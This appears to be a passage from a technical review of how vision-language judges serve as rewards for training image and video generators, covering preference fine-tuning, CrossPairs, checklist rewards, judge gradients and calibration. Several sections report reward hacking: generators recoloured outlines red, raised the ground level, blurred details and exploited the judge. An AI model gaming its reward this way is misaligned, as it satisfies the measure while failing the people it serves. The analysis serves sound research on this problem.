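Preference accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 1$, the fully trained model. Visual reasoning performance fell below a straight line between its values at the two endpoints, especially for small $\lambda$.

Su and colleagues interpret these losses as forgetting, but the readout also changed. The trained models replace the yes-probability with a new output layer, which starts from random weights and learns to produce a score from preference pairs alone. This could explain why the earliest checkpoints did worse on the visual tests than later ones, which gradual forgetting would not predict. It could also explain the merging result, since the output layer always came from the trained model and didn't fit a network that was mostly untuned.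 Some of the lost ability may therefore still be in the network but not be used by the new layer.

### Training the yes-probability on preferences

One of their experiments supports this explanation. Su and colleagues kept the yes-probability as the readout and trained it directly on preferences. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ as the yes-probabilities of the preferred and rejected pictures for "Is this a good image of: …?", the loss is

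$$-\ln \sigma(p_w - p_l).$$

Visual reasoning stayed near the untuned model's level early on and declined mildly afterwards, but preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with the new output layer.

The formula may be responsible for those 2 points. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so even if the judge gives one picture a yes-probability of 1 and the other 0, the model predicts that only 73% of people will prefer the first. When 90% of people do, the loss keeps pushing the two probabilities towards 1 and 0. Learning also slows as the probabilities approach these values, because each picture's gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$. Replacing the difference in probabilities inside the sigmoid with the difference in logit differences, $d_w - d_l$, would remove both the 0.73 limit and the factor $p(1-p)$. Su and colleagues do not report trying this.

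The paper calls its method "uncertainty calibration", but the method fits the judge to human preferences. The appendix describes the untuned yes-probability as poorly calibrated to those preferences and cites a table of accuracies as evidence. The paper reports no ECE, Brier score or comparison of stated probabilities with observed frequencies. The loss doesn't favour calibrated yes-probabilities either, because it treats a pair scored 0.9 and 0.5 the same as a pair scored 0.5 and 0.1. The method could therefore make a judge better or worse calibrated on questions of fact.

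### CrossPairs

The remedy that worked changes the training data. Su and colleagues split a score into a part $a(x)$ that depends only on the picture, such as its general attractiveness, and a part $m(x,c)$ for how well the picture fits the prompt. For two pictures with the same prompt, the difference in score is

$$\big[a(x_w) - a(x_l)\big] + \big[m(x_w,c) - m(x_l,c)\big],$$

and training can increase either bracket. A CrossPair uses one picture with a correct prompt $c_w$ and an incorrect one $c_l$. The first part cancels, leaving

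$$m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l).$$

The scorer can now lower the loss only by telling which text fits the picture.

Existing question sets supply these pairs without new human labels. Su and colleagues changed counts by one, reversed relations such as left and right, and swapped colours between objects. They mixed 37,444 such pairs with 119,765 ordinary preference pairs. Qwen3-2B trained on this mix matched the untuned model's visual average and predicted preferences as well as before (66.3%).

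Some losses remained, although better counting offset them in the average. Winoground accuracy was still 4.3 points below the untuned model's. On CV-Relation, a test of spatial relations, accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 87.3% for the untuned model and 78.9% after training on preferences alone. The visual tests have the same format as the CrossPairs, which may favour the method. MJ-Bench offers a more independent check because people labelled which of two generated images fits a prompt better. There, CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%.

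Su and colleagues also used the CrossPairs scorer to improve generators, measuring the results on GenEval, a test of objects, colours, positions and counts. They report average gains over competing scorers of 4.0% when the scorer selects the best of several images and 5.5% when it provides the reward for reinforcement learning. The lead over the best competitor was smaller. When the scorer selected from 50 candidates per prompt, SD-Turbo reached 64.5% and FLUX.1-Schnell 78.1%, compared with 62.4% and 75.7% for the best alternatives.

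CrossPairs made a much larger difference in reinforcement learning than in image selection. Without it, the same scorer was only slightly worse at selecting images. But when that scorer supplied the reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator's GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to 39% after 50. With CrossPairs, it reached 61.5%. The difference is larger in training because training moves the generator towards whatever the scorer overrates, while selection only chooses among images the generator already makes.

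These experiments all used the new output layer. No run combined CrossPairs with the yes-probability readout, although that readout had kept more visual reasoning than the new layer to begin with.

### Separate rewards for facts and taste

The Stanford results may mean that an untuned judge is the safer reward, because it is better at checking whether a picture matches its prompt. A scorer trained on preferences may give a high score to a well-lit picture of four apples when the prompt asked for three, and training a generator on those scores does little to correct the error.

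The results could also mean that an untuned judge is a poor proxy for taste. An accuracy of 56.6% on ImageRewardDB is not far above guessing. Even a perfect fact-checker would fall short of full agreement with people. For the pair with three and four apples, it would choose the correct picture and disagree with 60% of people. If both pictures matched the prompt, it would have no basis for choosing.

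Higher accuracy on visual tests doesn't guarantee that a judge will select better images. In Su and colleagues' comparison, VQAScore, which has no preference training, scored 79.2% on the visual tests, against 76.5% for HPSv3. But when each judge selected from 50 candidates, the images VQAScore chose had GenEval scores of 61.1% and 75.3% for the two generators, slightly below HPSv3's 62.4% and 75.5%.

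In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of reward in training. Their reward for facts is the share of "yes" answers on a checklist of yes/no questions, which can depend on one another, as in DSG. Qwen3.5-27B answers each question with a hard yes or no, and any question that depends on a failed one also counts as "no".

On 1,810 questions labelled by a person, Qwen3.5-27B was right 91.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93.0%, while always answering "yes" would have been right 70% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B, a weaker judge, was right on 99% of the questions labelled "yes" but only 49% of those labelled "no", so it would miss about half the faults. Putting all the questions in one prompt was slightly more accurate than asking them separately. This differs from what Zou and colleagues found with smaller models and videos, so the best way to ask probably depends on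 the judge.

A generator's popularity and its faithfulness to the prompt are related but different. Ban and colleagues used a checklist to score 11 generators on 310 long prompts from a public arena where people vote on images. Across all 11, the checklist and arena rankings had a correlation of about 0.64. Recraft V4 was 29th in the arena but 4th of the 11 on the checklist, while HunyuanImage 3.0 was 15th in the arena and 10th on the checklist.

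They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one reward at a time. Training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered the checklist score by about 14%. Training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 8% without improving either HPSv3 or PickScore, another preference score. Combining the checklist with PickScore, after normalizing each reward within its group, worked best. The table shows the share of checklist questions that each trained generator satisfied on the 310 prompts.

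| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Preference rewards can make a generator more or less faithful. HPSv3 made Stable Diffusion less faithful but FLUX slightly more so, and PickScore improved both. The combined reward was clearly better in each case, though training with it used the same kind of checklist as the test, which gave it an advantage.

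Human votes provide a test that doesn't depend on the checklist. In 1,899 comparisons, people preferred the Stable Diffusion model trained on the combined reward 64.1% of the time. Its largest lead was over the model trained on ImageReward (95.5%), and without those comparisons its overall share would be 60.0%. Its smallest leads were over the model trained on PickScore alone (56.2%) and the original generator (55.9%). Gemini 3 Flash picked the same winner as people in all six pairings, but often by a different margin. Against the model trained on HPSv3, the combined-reward model's win rate was 77.3% with Gemini as the judge and 63.0% with people.

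Replacing PickScore with yes/no questions about aesthetics made the results slightly worse. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the PickScore version in about 51.7% of comparisons, and the questions took roughly ten times as much computation. This favours using a judge's yes/no answers for facts and a preference model for taste, though the margin is small and the comparisons were judged by another vision-language model. The checklist used only yes or no answers, not their probabilities, so it remains untested whether yes-probabilities, calibrated or not, would have made a better reward.

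## Training generators with the judge's gradient

Some training methods use a judge's token probabilities as the reward, along with their gradient. The simplest is *Dual-Process Image Generation*, which corrects a generator one prompt at a time. For example, in an image for the prompt "a straw submerged in a glass of water", the straw should look bent because water bends light, but generators often miss effects like this. GPT-4o writes the question "Does the straw look bent underwater?", and training raises the probability that the judge answers "Yes".

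### One prompt at a time

The loss is the negative log-probability of the desired answer, read by teacher forcing:

$$L = -\sum_{k} \ln P(a_k \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}, \text{image, question})$$

The judge needs a clean picture, but most generators work on noisy ones. At each training step, the method therefore takes a picture the generator has already made, mixes it with noise to get $x_t$, and has the generator predict the direction $v_\theta(x_t)$ from clean picture to noise. One subtraction gives an estimate of the clean picture:

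$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t)$$

The judge scores this estimate, and the gradient runs back through the judge and a single pass of the generator. It changes only a LoRA correction to the generator's weights:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Training updates the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$, whose rank $r$ is between 8 and 16. The constant $\alpha$ is five times the rank, which multiplies the correction by five. With a much smaller $\alpha$, the picture doesn't show the correction's full effect, so the judge's rating is wrong.

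Training takes at most three minutes on one GPU. The table gives results on CommonsenseT2I, a set of 150 pairs of prompts that omit a detail that must be inferred by common sense. The judge was Idefics2, an open vision-language model, and GPT-4o classified each final picture as correct or incorrect.

| Generator | Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | Original | 24.4% | 44.5% |
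| Flux Schnell | Expanded by GPT-4o | 50.7% | 62.0% |
| Flux Dev | Original | 17.8% | 41.5% |
| Flux Dev | Expanded by GPT-4o | 44.2% | 58.2% |

Each prompt gets its own LoRA, trained on that prompt with a question that already contains the missing fact. The gains therefore measure how well the judge's gradient can fix a known fault, not whether the generator improves on prompts it has not trained on. In one example, however, a LoRA trained on a living room seen from a robot vacuum's height also lowered the camera in pictures of a museum and a car park.

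GPT-4o is also an imperfect grader, agreeing with one person's labels on 81.8% of 1,200 pictures. A test of horizon height avoids this problem by measuring the result with a separate network that estimates camera perspective. The user draws a red line on the picture, and the judge checks whether the horizon matches it. The horizon's average distance from the line was 0.220 of the picture's height with no control, 0.192 with an expanded prompt and 0.171 after training. Training with the gradient therefore did slightly better than expanding the prompt.

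The red lines also led to reward hacking. When a red line set the desired thickness of a cartoon's outlines, training sometimes turned the outlines red. In another case, the judge had to find a marked point in the foreground or background, and the generator drastically raised the ground level to meet this condition. Both pictures arguably satisfy the question as written, so even a perfectly calibrated judge could have approved them.

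### From one question to many

*Diffusion-DRF* trains a video generator on thousands of prompts instead of one. Its baseline version asks a single question, "Does this video match the prompt?", and uses the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. The full version asks many questions of three kinds:

- **Alignment.** A language model breaks the caption into parts such as objects, colours, motion and camera movement, and the judge checks each part.
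- **Physics.** The judge looks for defects such as objects passing through each other or liquids that flow the wrong way.
- **Visual quality.** The judge looks for blur, flicker, compression marks and similar faults.

For the last two kinds, the judge also sees ten frames of a real video with the same caption. The first version of *Diffusion-DRF* explains that judges shown only a generated clip tend to be inconsistent or too harsh about physics. The judge also answers the same questions about the real video, and training makes these target answers more likely for the generated one. However, the method keeps only cases where every target answer is "Yes", so it still always expects that answer. It is unclear how this fits with the questions about defects, where the answer for a good video should be "No".

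Each target answer continues with a written explanation, and the loss covers every token of it:

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_t \ln P\big(a_i^{(t)} \mid \text{videos}, q_i, a_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

The gradient then passes through the decoder and the last $K$ denoising steps, with $K=4$ in the main runs. The exact readout is somewhat uncertain because the formulas use log-probabilities, but the caption of the method's diagram calls the reward a "logit difference", which would not saturate in the same way.

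### A benchmark with judges of its own

The video results here come from *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores videos on 18 dimensions in five categories: creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics. "Overall" is the mean of the five category scores.

The benchmark relies heavily on judges similar to those used in training. The four categories other than common sense have 16 dimensions. For seven, a vision-language model answers yes/no questions about the video, such as "Does the color of the river change?" For another four, it describes the video and a language model compares the description with the prompt. The remaining five use other tools, such as face recognition or point tracking. Zheng and colleagues collected human preferences to check their scores, but a generator trained to score well with one vision-language model may still get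 undeserved high scores from another that makes the same errors.

The generator in these runs is Wan2.1-1.3B. VideoAlign is a reward model trained on human preferences between videos. The camera motion column is measured by point tracking, so it doesn't depend on a vision-language model.

| Training | Overall | Physics | Controllability | Camera motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.99 | 48.40 | 26.59 | 20.68 |
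| Flow-GRPO | 50.64 | 54.37 | 25.48 | 19.32 |
| PickScore gradient | 49.62 | 51.13 | 23.88 | 22.84 |
| VideoAlign gradient | 53.55 | 54.26 | 26.32 | 23.15 |
| Single question, 7B judge | 53.70 | 55.61 | 26.64 | 19.44 |
| Full method, 1B judge | 53.10 | 56.21 | 24.33 | 28.40 |
| Full method, 3B judge | 53.72 | 54.42 | 25.95 | 23.15 |
| Full method, 7B judge | 55.38 | 56.85 | 27.98 | 24.69 |

*Diffusion-DRF* reports a gain of "4.74%" over Flow-GRPO, which is a difference of 4.74 points on the benchmark's scale. The full method gained 2.39 points over the untrained generator, and the rest of the difference, nearly half, arises because Flow-GRPO made the generator worse. The Flow-GRPO run also trained only a LoRA, while the full method updated the whole diffusion network, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the judge's gradient.

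About 70% of the 2.39-point gain comes from physics. But physics improved with every reward in the table, even PickScore, which rates still images and so cannot measure motion. The materials dimension, which covers things like mixing colours and burning, is the clearest example. It rose from 36 to 67 with PickScore and to 76 with the full method. Much of the physics gain therefore probably comes from something the runs share, such as the training prompts, rather than from the judge's questions about physics.

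The table reports the best checkpoint of each run, which favours every trained model over the untrained one. If the scores of five checkpoints varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best would be about 0.5 points above their average without any real improvement. The single-question version leads the untrained generator by only 0.71 points.

The single-question version declined when training continued past its best score, as did the VideoAlign run after an early rise. PickScore's results fell almost from the start. Only the full method stayed above the untrained generator throughout. *Diffusion-DRF* attributes the decline to reward hacking, because superficial cues can raise the probability of a single "Yes" while specific requirements remain unmet. Saturation alone would make training stall rather than get worse, but it could contribute because Adam can keep taking large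 steps after the gradient has shrunk and little useful signal is left. It would help to plot the yes-probability next to the benchmark score, because a rising probability with a falling score would mean that the generator was exploiting the judge.

The full method also leads to a form of reward hacking if the visual-quality questions are left out. The generator then blurs details, because the judge can't penalize faults it can't detect. The first version of *Diffusion-DRF* measured imaging quality separately. The score was 60.9 for the untrained generator, 57.2 after training on alignment and physics questions, and 60.6 after training on those plus visual-quality questions.

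### Frames, denoising steps and explanations

These are the Overall scores when one part of the full method changes:

| Setting | Overall |
|---|---|
| Full method: 10 frames, $K=4$, short explanations | 55.38 |
| 8, 6, 4 or 2 frames | 54.80, 52.19, 51.45, 50.83 |
| $K$ = 3, 2 or 1 | 55.05, 54.36, 53.16 |
| No frames from a real video | 53.15 |
| Long explanations, after 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 steps | 54.25, 53.31, 51.89 |
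| Alignment questions only | 52.15 |
| Alignment and physics | 53.55 |
| Alignment and visual quality | 53.92 |
| Yes/no answers without explanations | 53.55 |

The number of frames given to the judge matters most. With six or fewer, training left the generator below its starting score of 52.99. This fits the finding that judges miss events that fall between frames. A judge given two frames of a clip can misjudge the motion, and the gradient then pushes the generator towards that mistake. More denoising steps also helped, but moving from $K=1$ to $K=4$ raised memory use from 56 to 75 gigabytes per GPU.

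Asking more questions did not by itself improve the score. The single-question version scored 53.70, compared with 52.15 for alignment questions alone and 53.15 for the full set of questions and explanations without the real video frames. The comparison isn't strict, since the single-question score is the best of several checkpoints and the question-set runs stopped at 2,000 steps. Still, much of the full method's advantage seems to depend on the visual-quality questions and the real video. Adding physics questions to alignment questions raised the physics score by only 0.14 points.

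The evidence on explanations is weaker still. The row without explanations has exactly the same scores as the row for alignment and physics, both Overall and in all five categories, which would almost never happen with two different training runs. In the first version of the paper, these numbers appear only under alignment and physics, so they probably belong there. If so, there is no reliable result for training without explanations.

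Some other rows are also uncertain because the two versions differ. The score of 55.38 is listed under $K=3$ in the first version and $K=4$ in the second, and the eight-frame score changes from 53.21 to 54.80. The general trends are the same in both versions, but small differences between rows mean little.

Explanations could help in principle. If the prompt asks for a pink bowl, the target explanation may contain the word "pink", and making that word more likely pushes the generator directly towards the right colour. But the explanation also contains many words that have little to do with the video. As with the number words in a counting question, each token's gradient has a total weight of one minus its probability. If the target answer "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and the fifty tokens of the explanation average 0.8, the answer has a total weight of 0.4 and the explanation 10, so less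 than 4% of the weight goes to the answer.

The long explanations had more than 100 words, which diluted the verdict further. The paper attributes the early decline of those runs to irrelevant words. The explanations also reuse details from the questions, so the judge can predict "pink" because it has just read the word. The word's probability is then high whatever the bowl looks like, and its gradient is small.

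In a blind comparison on 200 prompts, people judged the full method's videos a better match to the prompt 29% of the time and the untrained generator's better 17% of the time, with ties in the other 54%. If each prompt counts once, that is 58 wins against 34 losses, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. The method also raised the Overall score of a second generator, CogVideoX, from 49.52 to 51.89.

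### Using the gradient as a map

Token-level video reinforcement learning (TVRL), a form of group-relative training from Wang and colleagues, uses the judge's gradient without sending it into the generator. Ordinary GRPO gives a whole video one advantage, so it changes the parts that were already right as much as the part that was wrong. TVRL keeps the single advantage but uses the size of the judge's gradient to determine where the update goes.

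A language model turns each prompt into five yes/no questions whose correct answer is "Yes". For video $i$ and question $j$, the reward $R_{ij}$ is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. The video's overall reward is the average of $R_{ij}$ over the five questions. Comparing the overall rewards of four videos for the same prompt gives each video's group-relative advantage $A_i$.

Next, TVRL divides the video into cells, each covering a small area at a certain time. It adds up the absolute gradient in each cell $g$, smooths the result and scales it so that the weights add up to 1. Leaving out the smoothing, the weights are

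$$w_{ijg} = \frac{|\partial R_{ij}/\partial x_g|}{\sum_{h} |\partial R_{ij}/\partial x_h|}.$$

Finally, let $u_{ig}(\theta)$ be the mean log-probability that the generator, with weights $\theta$, gives to its own denoising move in cell $g$. The likelihood ratio in GRPO becomes a weighted one:

$$\rho_{ij} = \exp\Big(\sum_g w_{ijg}\,\big[u_{ig}(\theta) - u_{ig}(\theta_{\text{old}})\big]\Big)$$

Before clipping, the update is proportional to $A_i \rho_{ij} \sum_g w_{ijg} \nabla_\theta u_{ig}$. If a video has four cells with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first cell's moves get 70% of the weight instead of 25%. With equal weights, the method reduces to ordinary GRPO.

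The map is unsigned, and all five questions share one advantage. If a video fails one question but still scores higher than the rest of its group, its advantage is positive, so the update also reinforces the region linked to the failed question.

The scaling has a useful consequence for calibration. If "Yes" and "No" are the only answers and $d$ is the logit difference, then $|\partial \ln p/\partial x_g| = (1-p)\,|\partial d/\partial x_g|$. The factor $1-p$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weights, so it cancels:

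$$w_g = \frac{|\partial d/\partial x_g|}{\sum_h |\partial d/\partial x_h|}$$

Saturation therefore doesn't affect the map unless the gradient is too small to compute, and temperature doesn't affect it either. Recalibration can change TVRL only through the advantages. The cancellation is only approximate for TVRL's actual readout, which uses the full vocabulary and so includes some gradient from the judge's phrasing. *Diffusion-DRF*, by contrast, keeps the factor $1-p$ in the update, where it weights each question.

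### Results of routing the update

Wang and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo-1.5 for 100 steps and evaluated every run at that point, so no run benefited from choosing its best checkpoint. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of VBench-2.0 Overall scores over three seeds. The untrained generator scored 54.09.

| Reward model | GRPO | TVRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 54.18 ± 0.23 | 55.54 ± 0.42 | 1.36 |
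| VideoScore2 | 54.66 ± 0.16 | 55.99 ± 0.33 | 1.33 |
| UnifiedReward2 | 54.82 ± 0.47 | 56.67 ± 0.19 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, yes/no questions | 54.54 ± 0.38 | 57.69 ± 0.13 | 3.15 |

With ordinary GRPO, all four runs ended within 0.75 points of the untrained generator, so the choice of reward hardly mattered. The map produced most of the improvement. It helped with every reward and with two other ways of adding noise during sampling. With one of these, from DanceGRPO, the generator still ended slightly below its starting score when trained with TVRL (53.52, compared with 50.84 for GRPO).

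In a blind test, eight annotators compared how well outputs matched the prompt. They preferred TVRL to GRPO in 36.3% of comparisons and GRPO to TVRL in 23.3%. Against the untrained generator, they preferred TVRL in 31.3% and the untrained generator in 19.2%. Excluding ties, TVRL won about 61% of comparisons with GRPO and 62% with the untrained generator, similar to the 63% for *Diffusion-DRF* against its own untrained generator.

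Between GRPO and TVRL with the Qwen judge, the physics score rose by 8.63 points and creativity by 5.68, but controllability barely changed (31.57 to 31.64). This is unexpected because the five questions check whether the video follows the prompt, and controllability is the category closest to that. The map may help by concentrating changes on the parts of the video that matter in general, and not only by correcting the specific fault.

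Tests with other maps partly support this:

| Weights, with Qwen3.5-9B as judge | Overall |
|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 54.54 |
| Different for each frame, equal within it | 56.47 |
| Smoothed over 7 × 7 cells | 57.08 |
| Smoothed over 3 × 3 cells (TVRL) | 57.69 |
| No smoothing | 55.10 |
| 3 × 3, with the weights shuffled first | 53.70 |
| From DINOv2 features | 55.48 |

DINOv2, a general vision network, has no access to the questions or the reward, but using its map still gave a gain of 0.94 points, about 30% of TVRL's improvement. The rest depended on the judge's gradient, though knowing which frames to change was enough to get most of it. Without smoothing, isolated spikes in the gradient account for too much of the update.

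### Where the gradient lands

*Diffusion-DRF* uses heatmaps to argue that its gradient is concentrated where the error is. In one example, the generator gave a turtle's shell the wrong colour. The full method's gradient was concentrated on the shell, VideoAlign's was spread over the frame, and the single-question version's fell between the two. These are a few selected examples, and the paper does not measure how often the bright areas coincide with real faults. The heatmaps also show only the size of the gradient, so they would look the same whether it pushed the shell towards the right colour or away from it.

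Wang and colleagues ran a controlled test on this point. They placed two generated videos side by side, one containing object A and the other object B, and asked the judge whether A was present, then whether B was. They repeated this with the videos swapped, so that a general preference for one side would cancel. Let $L(A, AB)$ be the share of the map in the left half when the question is about A and A is on the left. Their measure is

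$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(A,AB) - L(B,AB) + L(B,BA) - L(A,BA)\big].$$

A map that doesn't depend on the question gives $D=0$, and the share of the map on the video the question is about is $\tfrac{1}{2} + D/2$. On the 20 pairs where both objects were clearly visible, $D$ was 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 7.8. So the map does depend on the question, but only 52.7% of it fell on the video the question was about.

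Changing the question mostly shifted the map's weight between frames. The maps for the two questions differed by 28.8 points in how they divided their weight among frames, but by only 8.3 points in how they divided it across the picture. The spatial difference may be small because the training settings gave the judge 20 frames of 32 by 64 pixels, which makes a grid of two by four patches per time slot. A judge given higher-resolution frames might produce a more precise map.

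The test also covers only objects that are present, but during training the gradient matters most when something is missing or wrong. If a scene should contain a piano but doesn't, it's not obvious where the gradient should be largest.

### Looking for a test of calibration

None of the three papers measures the judge's calibration or compares raw with recalibrated rewards. *Dual-Process Image Generation* calls its yes-probabilities "interpretable" but does not check them against observed frequencies. Su and colleagues' "uncertainty calibration" fits the yes-probability to human preferences, but they did not use the resulting judge to train a generator. *RewardDance* (2025) also optimizes a generator with a yes-probability. It trains a vision-language model to answer "yes" if the second of two images is better, then trains the generator to maximize the probability of "yes" rather than its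 logarithm. Training on labelled comparisons might improve the judge's calibration, but using the trained judge as a reward does not test whether better calibration helps.

*Dual-Process Image Generation* reports numbers that allow an indirect check of calibration. For the 1,200 pictures labelled by one person, it gives each judge's accuracy and its "sensitivity", the mean probability of the correct answer minus the mean probability of the wrong one. A judge that is always completely certain and has accuracy $a$ has a sensitivity of $a - (1-a) = 2a-1$. A calibrated judge with confidence $c$ is right with probability $c$, so its sensitivity is the average of $(2c-1)^2$. For example, at 81% accuracy, a judge that is always certain has a sensitivity of 0.62, whereas a calibrated judge that is 81% confident about every picture has 0.38.

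| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity if always certain | Reported sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 72.5% | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.9% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Idefics2 | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.6% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Every judge except LLaVA comes close to the value for constant certainty. A calibrated judge could reach that value only if its confidence were always either 50% or 100%, which is implausible. Much more likely, these judges put nearly all their probability on one answer for most pictures and were wrong about a fifth of the time, which would mean an ECE of roughly 0.2. Some of those errors may be the annotator's.

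LLaVA's figures, by contrast, are compatible with good calibration. Yet training with Idefics2 instead of LLaVA improved results on CommonsenseT2I by 14.5%. An overconfident judge can therefore still provide a useful gradient, and a more accurate judge can be the better choice even if it is less well calibrated. The comparison does not show what would happen if Idefics2 were equally accurate but better calibrated.

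### Readout, questions and judge size

These runs do allow some comparison of the other choices, although several of them change more than one thing at once.

| What changed | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout: written answers or log-probabilities | GRPO with Qwen3.5-9B | All variants between 54.28 and 54.54 |
| Questions: share that test the right fact | *Dual-Process Image Generation* | Gain rose from 20.1 to 28.2 points |
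| Questions: one or three per prompt | TVRL | 51.34 and 55.69 |
| Judge: 3B or 7B parameters | *Diffusion-DRF* | 53.72 and 55.38 |
| Judge: 0.8B, 4B or 9B parameters | TVRL | 51.85, 56.02 and 57.69 |

The readout made almost no difference in the one test that varied it. Wang and colleagues kept the judge and the questions fixed and based the score on either the judge's written answers or the log-probability of the target answers. A third variant with an early form of the map did no better. But none of these runs scored far from the untrained generator's 54.09, so training had little effect with any readout. The test also used GRPO, where the readout affects only the advantages. In backpropagation, it affects the gradient itself. The only comparison of readouts in that setting is Kumari and colleagues' image-editing experiment, in which probabilities normalized over "Yes" and "No" did slightly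 better than full-vocabulary ones.

Better questions clearly helped in *Dual-Process Image Generation*. GPT-4o's automatically generated questions checked the intended fact 82% of the time, and replacing them with questions based on the benchmark's own answers added 8.1 points with the same judge, readout and training procedure. In TVRL, training with one question per prompt left the generator nearly 3 points worse than before training, while training with three improved it. Changing the number of questions in TVRL changes both the reward and the map, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

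Larger judges also gave better results within each model family, and TVRL made the generator worse when it used the smallest Qwen3.5 judge. These runs don't isolate the cause, because a larger judge may detect more visual detail, follow the question more closely, have a cleaner gradient and be calibrated differently.

A direct test would keep the judge, the questions and the training procedure fixed and change only the temperature. Researchers would label some of the generator's outputs, fit one temperature for each type of question, and train once with the raw probabilities and once with the corrected ones. A third run, with probabilities more extreme than the raw ones, would show whether results worsen as calibration does. Measuring calibration again after training would show whether the correction still works on the generator's new outputs.

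For video, such a test would take a lot of compute. If Overall scores vary between seeds by about 0.35 points, as in the TVRL runs, three runs per setting would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 points. Detecting 0.4 points would take about twelve runs per setting, and one TVRL run with VideoAlign took about 22 hours. The test would take far less compute with *Dual-Process Image Generation*, which needs three minutes per prompt. Training on both prompts of all 150 CommonsenseT2I pairs would take about 15 hours on a single GPU. Each run uses only one question, so a temperature could only change how much each picture counts relative to the others, but that would be enough to test whether giving confident mistakes more weight helps.
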